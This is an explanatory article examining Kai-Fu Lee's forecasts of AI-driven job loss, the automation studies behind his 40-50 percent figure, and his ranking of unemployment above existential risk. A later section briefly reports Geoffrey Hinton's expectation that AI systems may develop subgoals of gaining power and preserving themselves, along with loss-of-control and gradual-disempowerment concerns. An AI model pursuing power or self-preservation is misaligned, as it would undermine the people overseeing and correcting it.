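# Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI will replace 40 to 50 percent of jobs within fifteen years

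## What did Kai-Fu Lee predict, and for when?

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and author. Since 2017 he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over about half of human work within ten to twenty years. He was born in Taipei in 1961, moved to Tennessee as a boy, studied computer science at Columbia University and wrote his 1988 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on speech recognition. In *We Are Here To Create*, Lee recalled that as a student he expected to help figure out how the brain works and how a computer could become as smart. He then led projects on speech and natural language at Apple, according to the biography on the site of his book *AI Superpowers*. He later worked at the computer maker Silicon Graphics before joining Microsoft, where he founded the Beijing research lab in 1998. He ran Google China from 2005 to 2009, then left to start a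 venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures. In 2023 he founded an AI company, 01.AI.

Sinovation invests in the companies whose effects Lee forecasts. Klein (2017), in *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*, reported him saying that half of the firm's $1.3 billion of investments since 2009 had been in AI. In a 2018 podcast interview, Voices in AI's *Episode 74*, he listed the work these companies were trying to take over: customer service, telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking, loan approval, fast food and checkout. He guessed that this came to 150 million jobs worldwide, and said that seeing such products had prompted him to write his book. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, an account of a later talk by Lee, reported that 80 percent of Sinovation's AI companies aim mainly to replace people. An investor in that position sees early what the machines can do, but he also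 profits when customers and other investors believe they can do a great deal. He can learn little from his portfolio about jobs that do not exist yet. When the podcast's host pressed him on new jobs, Lee said he could not name what would replace the 150 million.

### What "replacing" a job can mean

Lee's forecast is easy to misquote, partly because "replace" can refer to several different events. For example, in his Council on Foreign Relations talk *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he described a dishwashing machine he had invested in. It cost $300,000 and would pay for itself in a year and a half at a restaurant that employs five dishwashers. That implies a saving of about $40,000 per dishwasher per year, so a restaurant with only one would need more than seven years to recover the cost.

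The dishwashing is *technically automatable* in both restaurants because existing technology could do it, whether or not the owner buys the machine. *Displacement* happens only where an owner buys the machine and the dishwashers lose their jobs or the owner no longer needs to hire any. *Net unemployment*, as Lee uses the idea, is the share of workers left without a job after accounting for slow adoption and newly created jobs. If all five dishwashers are displaced and four find other work, one is unemployed.

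Lee makes these distinctions himself when he speaks at length. On the podcast he said that his book was about "technical capability as opposed to actual employment", because labor unions, pensions, regulation and employers' loyalty to their staff also affect what happens to a job. Asked how many jobs would be displaced, he guessed 20 to 45 percent in fifteen years, and a little later spoke of 25 or 30 percent. He also said that he was not predicting 50 percent unemployment.

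Lee's forecast is also ambiguous because he has applied his "half" to both jobs and tasks. A machine that does half of the tasks in every job would not necessarily eliminate any jobs, although Lee thinks employers would then need fewer people.

### 2017: half of all jobs

Lee made the earliest version of the forecast in April 2017, on the American business channel CNBC. *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as saying that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs". He added that AI would create enormous wealth and wipe out poverty. He named no country, and by Ma's account the ten-year deadline came later.

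That summer the state newspaper China Daily covered a Chinese-language book on AI that Lee had written with Wang Yonggang. In *Shaping a smart world*, Xing (2017) reported their prediction that AI would replace about half of present jobs "in the near future", those requiring "less than five seconds of thinking". The reasoning behind this rule of thumb is that if a worker hardly has to think, a machine can learn the response. The rule gives no date and is a poor guide to which jobs go first. A driver makes most decisions in far less than five seconds, yet Lee later predicted that American driving jobs would not end for fifteen to twenty years. He and Wang were fairly hopeful about what would follow, and expected at least half of people to find new positions working alongside machines.

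Lee first gave dates in November. On the 1st, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that AI "can do 50% of current job tasks in next 10-15 years", as Klein reported. This claim was about the tasks AI could do, rather than the jobs it would take over. Twelve days later, back on CNBC, he went further. According to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner*, he said that AI would take over half of all human jobs within the next decade. He said office work would go first because software alone could do it, whereas much manual work needed hand-eye coordination that machines still lacked.

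It seems fair to hold Lee to 2027. The ten-year sentence is Futurism's paraphrase, not a quotation, which would be a reason for caution if it were the only evidence. But Quartz, in a Chinese-language interview, also reported that he believed half of occupations would be automated within ten years. Ma recounts that when Fortune's editor-in-chief reminded Lee in 2024 that the deadline was three years away, he stood by it.

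### 2018: the book and its qualifier

In February 2018 Lee again made a forecast about tasks. He wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won't destroy jobs* (2018) that "it will soon be obvious" that AI and robots can do half of our job tasks better and at almost no cost. He didn't say how soon, but he did give dates for drivers. When an Uber driver in Massachusetts asked when self-driving cars would take his job, Lee told him fifteen to twenty years. He wrote that a driver in China would have had about ten years, or fifteen with luck. On the podcast, he also predicted that bank tellers would be largely gone in ten years and that the number of translators, which the host said was growing, would be falling within five. These forecasts for single occupations are in some ways more useful than the 40 to 50 percent figure because they are easier to check, for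 example by counting bank tellers in 2028.

*AI Superpowers*, his first book in English, came out on September 25, 2018. It is mainly about the rivalry between China and the United States in AI, and it contains the most careful version of the forecast. Within ten to twenty years, Lee estimated, people would be "technically capable of automating 40 to 50 percent" of American jobs, a sentence quoted in Mal Warwick on Books' *AI Superpowers is the best book about artificial intelligence I've read*. Here the share is a range and so is the deadline, the claim covers one country, and the word "technically" limits it to what machines could do. (How he got to 40 to 50 percent is a matter for the next section.)

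McGregor (2018), in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, and a columnist whose interview with Lee appears on Sinovation Ventures' site both give the forecast a single deadline of fifteen years, the midpoint of the range. McGregor, a friend of Lee's who had read an advance copy, guessed that reviewers would seize on the number and asked readers to notice the qualifier "technical ability". The columnist passed on Lee's caveat that AI being able to replace half of all jobs does not mean that it will. A reviewer for AI and Faith also noted that Lee does not expect actual job losses to be that high.

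Lee was even more guarded in *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, an essay that The Wall Street Journal published the same month. He gave no percentage and called the scale of the effect on jobs unknown, though he was sure of the general direction.

Lee was less precise in interviews that year. In *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview with the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum, he widened the claim from the United States to the whole world, saying that about half of the world's jobs were "in danger". Whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years was "debatable", he said, "but it's inevitable". He argued that competition will force companies to automate because, once a system is running, the owner pays for little more than servers, electricity and bandwidth.

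That argument explains a good deal about his wording. If competition eventually turns every technical possibility into a lost job, then "could replace" and "will replace" differ only in timing, and a speaker who believes this will switch between them without feeling that he has changed his claim. But timing is most of what matters when checking a forecast with a deadline. A job that machines could do in 2033 but that a person still holds in 2050 would be consistent with the sentence in the book and count heavily against what he said on CNBC.

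### "I would say displaceable"

The shift is easiest to see in Lee's interview with Scott Pelley on *60 Minutes*, which aired on January 13, 2019. The transcript is in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*.

Pelley asked what sort of jobs AI would take. Lee began with people who drive for a living, whose jobs he said would see more disruption in 15 to 20 years, then mentioned chefs and waiters, and automated stores and restaurants. He said that all together, in fifteen years, "that's going to displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world", although his range for drivers extended to 20 years. When Pelley asked whether technology would displace 40 percent of the world's jobs, Lee answered, "I would say displaceable".

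By adding a suffix, Lee had changed his forecast from how many jobs will be lost to how many machines will be able to do. Pelley did not ask about the change. He asked what this would do to the fabric of society, and Lee replied that people had got over the steam engine, the sewing machine and electricity, but that "this 40 percent, whether it is 15 or 25 years", was coming faster. Within a few sentences, he had also extended the possible deadline by ten years. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that 40 percent of jobs would be gone by 2034, or that machines would be able to do 40 percent of them by 2044.

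### From "could" to "will"

Journalists writing about the interview mixed the two claims, sometimes within one article. *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019), a Fortune preview published three days before the broadcast, has "could" in the headline but "will be replaced by robots" in the text. It also gives 15 to 25 years for drivers instead of 15 to 20. Another preview, Oleck's *Remember Elon Musk's Scary Warning Against AI?*, has "will replace 40 percent" in the line under the headline but "could be done by machines" in the article. BigDATAwire's *AI to Displace 40% of World's Jobs, Predicts 'Oracle of AI'* (2019), published after the broadcast, omits "displaceable" from both the headline and the opening sentence.

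Some of the firmer wording was Lee's own. He said "going to displace" on camera, just as he had said "will probably replace" on CNBC. At least one journalist used a more cautious verb than he did. In *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), from the Boston radio station WBUR, the host wrote that AI "could" make half of today's jobs obsolete, while Lee, who gave no number in the published highlights, said that over 15 to 20 years it "will displace a lot of people's jobs".

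### The deadlines

The table sets out the main versions, with the year by which each falls due if the count starts when Lee spoke or published.

| Date and occasion | Share | Jobs or tasks | United States or world | Can be judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017, CNBC | 50% | Jobs | No country named | No deadline |
| Mid-2017, Chinese book with Wang | About 50% | Jobs | No country named | No deadline ("near future") |
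| November 1, 2017, MIT talk | 50% | Tasks | No country named | 2027–2032 |
| November 13, 2017, CNBC | 50% | Jobs | World | 2027 |
| February 2018, MIT Technology Review | 50% | Tasks | No country named | No deadline ("soon") |
| September 2018, *AI Superpowers* | 40–50% | Jobs, technically automatable | United States | 2028–2038, or 2033 in the fifteen-year version |
| 2018, Voices in AI | 20–45% | Jobs, displaced | No country named | 2033 |
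| 2018, IEEE Spectrum | About 50% | Jobs | World | 2033–2048 ("debatable") |
| January 2019, CBS News | About 40% | Jobs, "displaceable" | World | 2034, or 2044 at "25 years" |

The book is probably the best statement of Lee's considered forecast, because it gives a share of jobs, a country and a range of years together. It is also the hardest version to test. Employment statistics cannot settle it, since unemployment could be low in 2033 even if machines could do half of all American jobs, provided employers had been slow to install them. The CNBC version of November 2017 is about jobs that AI has actually taken over, so employment evidence is directly relevant to it, and its deadline comes first.

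## How did he arrive at 40 to 50 percent, and does the calculation hold?

Lee reached 40 to 50 percent by starting with an estimate from the accounting and consulting firm PwC that 38 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, then adding about 10 percent for a kind of job loss he thought PwC had missed. The total depends heavily on his choice of PwC's estimate over a much lower one. He then guessed how many people would be out of work based on how many jobs machines could do, with no published calculation to support that guess.

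Lee started from four earlier estimates in *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, an extract from his book that ran in Quartz. University of Oxford researchers estimated that machines could take over 47 percent of US jobs within a decade or two. A report for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put only 9 percent of US jobs at high risk. PwC's figure was 38 percent by the early 2030s. The consultancy McKinsey found that machines could already do around half of the world's work tasks.

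McKinsey estimated the share of tasks rather than jobs, so its figure is hard to compare with the others, and Lee leaves it out of his sum. The other three figures all describe American jobs, so something else must explain why they range from 9 to 47 percent.

### Rating occupations: 47 percent

The Oxford figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). It is an *occupation-based estimate*, meaning it rates whole occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do, and ended up with 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 they felt most confident about and read the description of each. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise.

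They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to the rest. Its inputs were nine O*NET ratings for things they expected machines to struggle with: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. The model learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1 and gave each occupation a score, *f*, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

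P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a 50 percent probability, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent, the line above which Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk". Bookkeeping clerks were at 98 percent and retail salespeople at 92. They then added up everyone who worked in a high-risk occupation in 2010 and got 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 percent were at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

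Frey and Osborne tested their model by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score only measures how well the model could reproduce the researchers' own opinions about which occupations could be automated. They acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until somebody automates it. They were also vague about the deadline ("perhaps a decade or two") and did not try to forecast how many people would work in each occupation.

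### Rating tasks: 9 percent, then 38

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates mainly because people with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Among retail salespeople, the figure was 4 percent.

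Arntz and colleagues therefore made a *task-based estimate*, which rates the separate tasks within a job and counts the jobs that consist mostly of automatable ones. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work, and matched each American respondent to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation rather than rating each task individually. Because the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, each person matched several probabilities. An algorithm estimated how the probabilities varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, gave more weight to the matches that fitted each person best, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. The model then gave every worker an individual probability.

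Most of Frey and Osborne's occupations had scored near one end of the scale or the other. Fewer individual workers scored near the ends, and only 9 percent of American workers were above the 70 percent line. This doesn't mean the other 91 percent of jobs are safe, because the count excludes a worker at 65 percent as well as one at 5 percent.

In PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth reanalyzed the same survey. They reproduced the OECD result but argued that it was an artifact of the method. When they gave the model more useful information about each worker, its predictions improved and spread back out toward the extremes, which put more people above 70 percent. Their version of the model gave 38 percent for the United States.

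PwC may well be right that 9 percent is too low, since a weak model's predictions tend to fall close to the average for everyone. But "improved" means closer to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, because the model was trained to predict those. A perfect model would reproduce them, including any mistakes. So PwC had a good argument against the OECD method, but a much weaker one for thinking that 38 percent of jobs are automatable.

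All three estimates therefore go back to the same 70 labels, and they are closer to three ways of processing one workshop's opinions from around 2013 than to three separate studies of the American economy. Those opinions are also dated. Frey and Osborne cited chatbots' failure to pass as human in text conversations as a sign that social skills were safe from automation, and chatbots have since become far better at conversation. Frey and Osborne's scores could be too low for office work even if they are too high for manual work.

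### Lee's extra 10 percent

Lee accepted PwC's 38 percent as a reasonable guess for what he calls *one-to-one replacement*, in which a machine takes over the tasks of a particular kind of worker. His examples are a warehouse robot that lifts and carries, and software that drives a taxi. The company that buys the machine may then lay off the workers.

Lee added *ground-up disruption*, in which a new company built around AI needs few workers and takes business from rivals that employ many. The job losses occur at the rivals, which have to cut staff to compete or go out of business. Lee estimated that this would affect about 10 percent of the US workforce and expected it to hit fast food, financial services, security and radiology hardest.

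The two add up to 48 percent, which he stated as 40 to 50 percent within ten to twenty years. He expected slow adoption and new jobs to reduce net unemployment to 20 to 25 percent, or perhaps 10 to 20. As an illustration, the table applies his percentages to a rounded total of 160 million American workers, so the head counts are not Lee's.

| Step | Share | Out of 160 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
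| One-to-one replacement | 38% | 61 million | PwC |
| Ground-up disruption | About 10% | 16 million | Lee's estimate |
| Technically automatable | 48%, stated as 40–50% | 77 million (64–80 million) | The sum |
| Net unemployment | 20–25% | 32–40 million | Lee's judgment |
| Net unemployment, milder case | 10–20% | 16–32 million | Lee's judgment |

The choice of 38 percent affects the result most. Lee calls it PwC's "high-end estimate", but PwC gave only one figure for the United States, so he presumably meant the higher of the two task-based estimates. If he had started from the OECD's 9 percent, the same sum would have come to 19 percent, or about 30 million jobs. He also treats every high-risk job as automatable. Under the model, a job that scores exactly 70 percent has a 30 percent chance of not being automatable, while some jobs that score below 70 percent will turn out to be automatable.

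Lee has published no derivation of the 10 percent. He does not say how many people work in the industries he lists or what share of them he expects to lose their jobs. He says this kind of disruption will "affect" about 10 percent of the workforce, with steep but not total cuts in the affected fields. He then adds the full 10 percent to his total as though every affected job were automatable. The number of jobs affected can be much larger than the number automated. Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, estimated that AI will reshape 50 to 55 percent of US jobs within two to three years, but expected many of those employees to keep the same or a similar role.

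The two groups probably overlap as well. Financial services is on Lee's list for ground-up disruption, but PwC had already rated 61 percent of US jobs in finance and insurance as high risk. Adding 10 percent on top counts some of those people twice. The correct total is

38% + 10% − (share of jobs in both groups)

If half of Lee's 10 percent is already in PwC's 38 percent, the total is 43 percent. If 61 percent of it is, as in finance, the total is about 42 percent. Even if the overlap were complete, the total would still be 38 percent. Double counting therefore makes the top of Lee's range hard to defend, but most of the range is still defensible if the 38 percent is right.

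Lee probably believed in "about half" first and found a more careful way to calculate it later. He was already saying 50 percent on CNBC in April 2017. That October he wrote in The Washington Post that "in the next decade, roughly half of all jobs will disappear". This was blunter than anything in the book, and it puts the ten-year deadline in his own words a few weeks before his November interview. 36Kr's *李开复华盛顿邮报专栏* (2017) reprints the article with a translation and introduction by Lee's firm, Sinovation. The introduction supports the claim with the Oxford study, not with PwC. Where Frey and Osborne wrote "potentially automatable", over perhaps a decade or two, the introduction states that robots will replace nearly half of US jobs within ten years. The calculation isn't wrong just because it came later, but that is a reason not to treat it as independent support for his earlier claims.

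### Companies that never hire the workers

Lee defends the extra 10 percent by arguing that economists ask whether a machine could do a worker's tasks, whereas an investor sees companies that reorganize the work so that nobody has to do them. His best example is the Chinese news app Toutiao. An editor reads articles, judges whether they suit the audience and talks to reporters, and in 2018 a task-based study would have found dozens of things in that job that no machine could do. Toutiao's founders built an algorithm that serves the editor's purpose, picking stories users want to read, without trying to automate those tasks.

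This is a good point, and examples outside AI support it. The consultancy Bain described online shopping as a way of automating retail, since a website and a payment system replace salespeople and cashiers without imitating either. This ground-up disruption arrived before robot cashiers, which would be a one-to-one replacement.

But Lee exaggerates how much the earlier studies missed. Frey and Osborne considered whether employers could simplify a task to suit a machine. They described how Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, guided its robots around warehouses with bar codes stuck to the floor. They also expected construction work to move into factories, where robots can do more of it. Machine-learning researchers helped make the Oxford labels, and Berriman, a machine-learning specialist, wrote PwC's study with its chief economist, so the difference isn't simply between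 economists and technologists, as Lee suggests it is.

Besides Toutiao, Lee gives as examples Smart Finance, a lender with no human loan officers, and the F5 Future Store, a Chinese shop with no employees on site. He gives no staff numbers for any of the three, or for the rivals they were supposed to put pressure on. A lender without loan officers may still need people to collect unpaid debts, and somebody has to keep an unstaffed shop supplied.

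In April 2018, five months before Lee's book came out, Toutiao's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized after Chinese regulators shut down another of the company's apps. He promised to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Reviewers mostly remove forbidden material and do not choose the day's stories, so Lee's statement that Toutiao employed no editors could still be true. It is much less clear that the example supports his conclusion that "there will be fewer workers". To show that, Lee would have to compare Toutiao's whole staff with the jobs lost at the news organizations it took readers from, and he does not attempt this.

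### From automatable jobs to unemployed people

The weakest step in Lee's calculation is his estimate of net unemployment, which is also the step that matters most to workers. He writes that social friction, regulation, inertia and new jobs "could" cut net unemployment to half of the technical figure or less, but he does not say how much of the reduction comes from each.

Using the round numbers above, halving the 77 million would require about 38 million jobs to survive or be replaced by other jobs. PwC guessed that 5 percent or more of British jobs in the 2030s might be AI and robotics-related jobs of kinds that did not exist in 2017. The same share in the United States would be 8 million. The other 30 million would have to come from slow adoption of AI or from growth in existing occupations.

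PwC expected automation to raise productivity and therefore incomes, and people to spend the extra money on things that are harder to automate, such as health care and personal services. Based on historical evidence, it thought this would eventually leave overall employment at a broadly similar level, although it called the net effect unclear. Lee took his largest number from PwC's study but did not explain why he rejected its far milder conclusion about employment.

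He may have been more pessimistic about new jobs. One of his lecture slides in *The Era of AI* is titled "AI Displaces Jobs Much More Than It Creates". It sorts occupations by whether AI will reach them in five, ten or fifteen years, but doesn't give the number of jobs created or lost. If he was right, most of the halving to 20 to 25 percent has to come from delay, and that figure could be a stage on the way to something worse. Delay would still help some workers. If a restaurant takes fifteen years to buy the dishwashing machine, some of its dishwashers will have retired or moved on by then.

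His 20 to 25 percent also matches an estimate in Bain's *Automation, older workers to shape US workforce in 2020s* that automation might eliminate that share of current US jobs and displace 40 million workers. Lee's book cites a Bain study for the claim that job losses and lower wages together will affect 80 percent of workers, according to AI and Faith's review. The match may still be a coincidence, since 20 to 25 is half of 40 to 50. Bain was also counting displaced workers, many of whom would find other jobs, so its figure cannot confirm Lee's estimate of how many would be left without one.

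Researchers still disagree about both assumptions behind Lee's halving. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment sorts them into three camps. The first expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade, the second expects gradual change over several decades or longer, and the third expects AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Only the first camp would find 20 percent net unemployment by the 2030s plausible.

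### From the United States to the world

Lee told CBS News that the figure was about 40 percent of the world's jobs, which goes well beyond the evidence in his book. The 38 percent is for the United States, the highest of the four countries for which PwC published results. The figure was 35 percent for Germany, 30 percent for the United Kingdom and 21 percent for Japan. Most of the variation came from differences in the work people do within the same industry. Japanese sales workers, for instance, spend less of their time on manual tasks and more on planning and organizing, and PwC rated about 25 percent of Japanese retail and wholesale jobs as high risk, compared with 44 percent in Britain.

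Adding Lee's 10 percent would bring Japan to 31 percent. None of these four countries is poor, and where wages are low, employers have less reason to buy a machine even when one exists. Of the four figures Lee compared, only McKinsey's was worldwide, and it counted tasks rather than jobs.

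## Why does he rank job loss above existential risk, and how did China and the United States receive his case?

Lee has used his forecast to argue that governments should worry about job loss before *existential risk from AI*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times essay, Lee (2017) called machines that outsmart or control people interesting to think about but not pressing. He wrote that such situations "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever", whereas the software that would put people out of work was already on sale.

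### The argument

In 2017 Lee saw no path from the best AI of the day to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The best AI then included the Google program that had just beaten the world's top Go player. Lee explained his view in his 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Newspapers seemed to report one breakthrough after another, he said, but most of these came from deep learning, which trains a large neural network on huge amounts of data from one field, such as loans or faces. Researchers were applying this single technique to more and more problems, much as electricity spread to countless uses without taking over the Earth.

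Lee counted one big breakthrough in 62 years of AI research and was "pretty confident" that human-level intelligence was more than twenty years away. He said that most of the people predicting disaster were not AI experts and that some wanted to sell books. On *60 Minutes* in January 2019, he told CBS News that AGI would not come "within the next 30 years, and possibly never". His reasons there were partly spiritual, as he believed in the soul and saw no way to explain love and compassion as computation.

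AI doesn't have to be that advanced to cause job loss. A lending program learns from past loans which borrowers repay, then picks new borrowers to maximize the lender's profit. It can put a loan officer out of work without having common sense or understanding what a loan is for.

Lee also thinks unemployment does harm that money can't repair. He wrote in *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* that everyone needs a sense of self-worth and that the Industrial Revolution wrongly taught people to get it from hard work. This was true of Lee himself, who worked a hundred hours a week until he was diagnosed with cancer. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that society had "brainwashed" people into treating work as the meaning of life.

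This argument had a gap even in 2017. Lee described general AI as "self-aware" software that could feel and understand emotions as well as reason across many fields. But an AI system could escape human control without feeling anything, so it could be dangerous even if Lee is right that no machine will ever love anyone. In a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, says he expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, which could lead them to view people as obstacles.

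He also ranks the two dangers by how soon they will arrive and says little about how bad they would be. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, told Fortune (2025) that even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe like extinction would be unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Given that figure, Lee's ranking is justified only if the chance is far below 1 percent or if there is little anyone can usefully do about it yet. The second position was reasonable in 2017, when nobody knew what an AGI would look like, but it becomes harder to defend as AGI gets closer.

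### After ChatGPT

Lee has since abandoned his timeline for AGI. In 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved" it. When the moderator at The Economic Club of New York (2024) asked how the pace of progress had caught him off guard, he said he had thought AGI needed five or six more huge breakthroughs and had found it inconceivable that teaching a machine to predict the next word would be enough.

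In early 2025 he told People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, that he hoped to see AI smarter than any human within a decade. That October he shortened this to about five years, according to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). By then he defined AGI more practically, as AI that is better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks, and no longer required it to feel anything.

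Lee's ranking of job loss above existential risk depended on job loss coming before AGI. In January 2019, he expected AI to be able to displace 40 percent of jobs by 2034 and expected AGI no earlier than 2049. By October 2025, he expected AGI in about 2030, before the 2034 date he had given for jobs.

He still ranks job loss above existential risk, although he has softened the ranking. At the Economic Club he called existential threats "legitimate problems" but set them aside because his audience had come to hear about business. Asked about solutions later in the session, he listed his "bigger worries" as public ignorance of what was coming, job loss and growing gaps between classes, companies and countries. He then added, with the phrase "not to mention", the risk that people might use AI to invent a biological weapon or manipulate elections. He also said he would favor a six-month pause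 in AI development if anyone could reliably enforce it, which he thought impossible. A year later he told People's Daily that laws should target specific harmful acts, since slowing the technology in general would make a country less competitive.

Apart from unemployment, Lee now mostly fears how people will use AI. In *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, Goldfisher reported from a 2025 conference that Lee worried more about humans misusing AGI than about machines becoming self-aware. Kabar reports his warning that companies are racing ahead without proper testing, and that superintelligent models could fall into the wrong hands or help to control society. He came closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI in a Financial Times interview, which he reposted in March 2026. He called it "almost certain" that a future bad outcome would come from an American company,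 through abuse or through an error that left a door open. The Chinese translation he posted refers more directly to AI going out of control because of a programming error.

If misuse is the main danger, Lee's support for open-source models needs a better defense than he has given. When the Economic Club's moderator raised bioweapons, Lee, whose company 01.AI was releasing open-source models at the time, replied that closed models were potentially more dangerous because fewer people understood them. He added that being open had not made the Linux operating system less secure. But programmers can fix a flaw in Linux, and nobody can recall a model that a terrorist has already downloaded.

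On December 2, 2026, he told a Fortune conference that a company could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300" (Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). The number is a figure of speech. He had already given the best models an IQ of roughly 300 in 2024, while admitting that it was not exactly IQ. He said AI's "fatal flaw" is that it cannot be held accountable, so every important task needs a human who directs the AI workers and answers to the board. He assumes that one person could direct thousands of workers far cleverer than himself, which people who fear losing control of AI doubt.

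### Those who rank the risks differently

Many of those people run or advise the companies building AI. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed. She told Fortune (2026) that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. The same article gives Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 percent. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts loss of control first among the core problems in *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, and does not list unemployment there or among its emerging priorities.

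In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) disputes the "too far off" argument. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, grants that self-driving cars took longer than their makers promised, but he notes how short forecasts for AGI have become. Elon Musk forecast 2026, Amodei 2026 or 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang 2029. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, expected it to take several more decades. Walsh concludes that AI will plausibly match human intelligence within our children's lifetimes. This contradicts Lee's "hundreds of years", but it doesn't show that a smarter machine would be hostile.

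Others still share Lee's order of priorities. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, complained that talk of doom was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, 2026). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li is impatient with extreme forecasts of either kind. She told an August 2026 conference that AI is a tool that will automate some of the tasks in a job and make others more valuable, The Current reported.

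The two dangers may also overlap. 80,000 Hours' emerging priorities include "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that gives them bargaining power. If that is right, mass job loss is one way humans could lose control, and Lee has been warning about the early stages of the problem he set aside.

### What he would do about the jobs

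Lee's remedies have changed much less than his views on AGI. In the 2017 essay he proposed paying people for "service jobs of love", such as taking an older person to the doctor or mentoring at an orphanage. The government would support people in financial need if they trained for a new job or committed to a set number of hours of such service. High taxes on the companies that profit from AI would fund the plan.

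Lee rejects a universal basic income, which would make regular, unconditional payments to everyone. He argues that Silicon Valley's leaders like the idea because they imagine what they would do with the money. A successful entrepreneur might use it to start a company, but a truck driver who has already lost a factory job would probably retrain for another job that AI is about to take. Lee wants governments to guarantee food, shelter and basic health care, and to expand creative work, social work and volunteering. He also wants society to stop judging jobs only by their economic value.

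The plan depends on people continuing to want human company, but at the Economic Club in 2024 Lee predicted that AI characters would make "wonderful friends" because they never lose patience, and that many children would have several. A year later he told People's Daily that AI has no emotions and cannot form a connection with anyone. In August 2026 he argued that people would entrust their children only to another person, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). He may well be right about childcare and nursing, but in 2018 he claimed only that such jobs would be a good stopgap for a couple of decades.

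In 2017 Lee expected most of the profits from AI to go to the United States and China, leaving other countries dependent on one or the other for welfare. In December 2026 he again called for taxing AI wealth, but conceded that poor countries probably won't have "the AI tycoons to tax".

### The American response

At Stanford, Lee discussed the future of work with the economists Susan Athey of Stanford and Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, he estimated that about 50 percent of jobs were likely to be automated "over the coming decades", a looser deadline than the one in his book. The summary records no challenge to the number. All three agreed that current AI was narrow, and both Lee and Athey wanted government support for retraining. They came closest to disagreeing about new jobs. Lee had said in his talk that AI would displace many more jobs than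 it created, while Brynjolfsson stressed that entrepreneurs could invent new categories of jobs built on creativity.

Some reviewers of the book, including McGregor and the AI and Faith reviewer, cared more about keeping readers from misreading the figure than about disputing it.

Lee has responded more to people who expect slow change. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he preferred the higher published estimates partly because think tanks had overlooked that the United States and China were both driving AI forward. Development in two countries may well produce better AI sooner, but this does not explain why a cautious bank would install it any faster. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, makes the current case for slow change in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, but argues that nothing a company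 achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some people argue that new jobs always appear, but Lee at first did not accept that this would happen with AI. He wrote in 2017 that earlier technological revolutions replaced artisans with assembly-line workers, while AI would simply remove jobs. By 2024 he had retreated to a much smaller claim about timing, which is easier to defend. He told the Economic Club that he was open to the optimistic view over 30 to 50 years, but that old jobs would disappear faster than new ones arrived.

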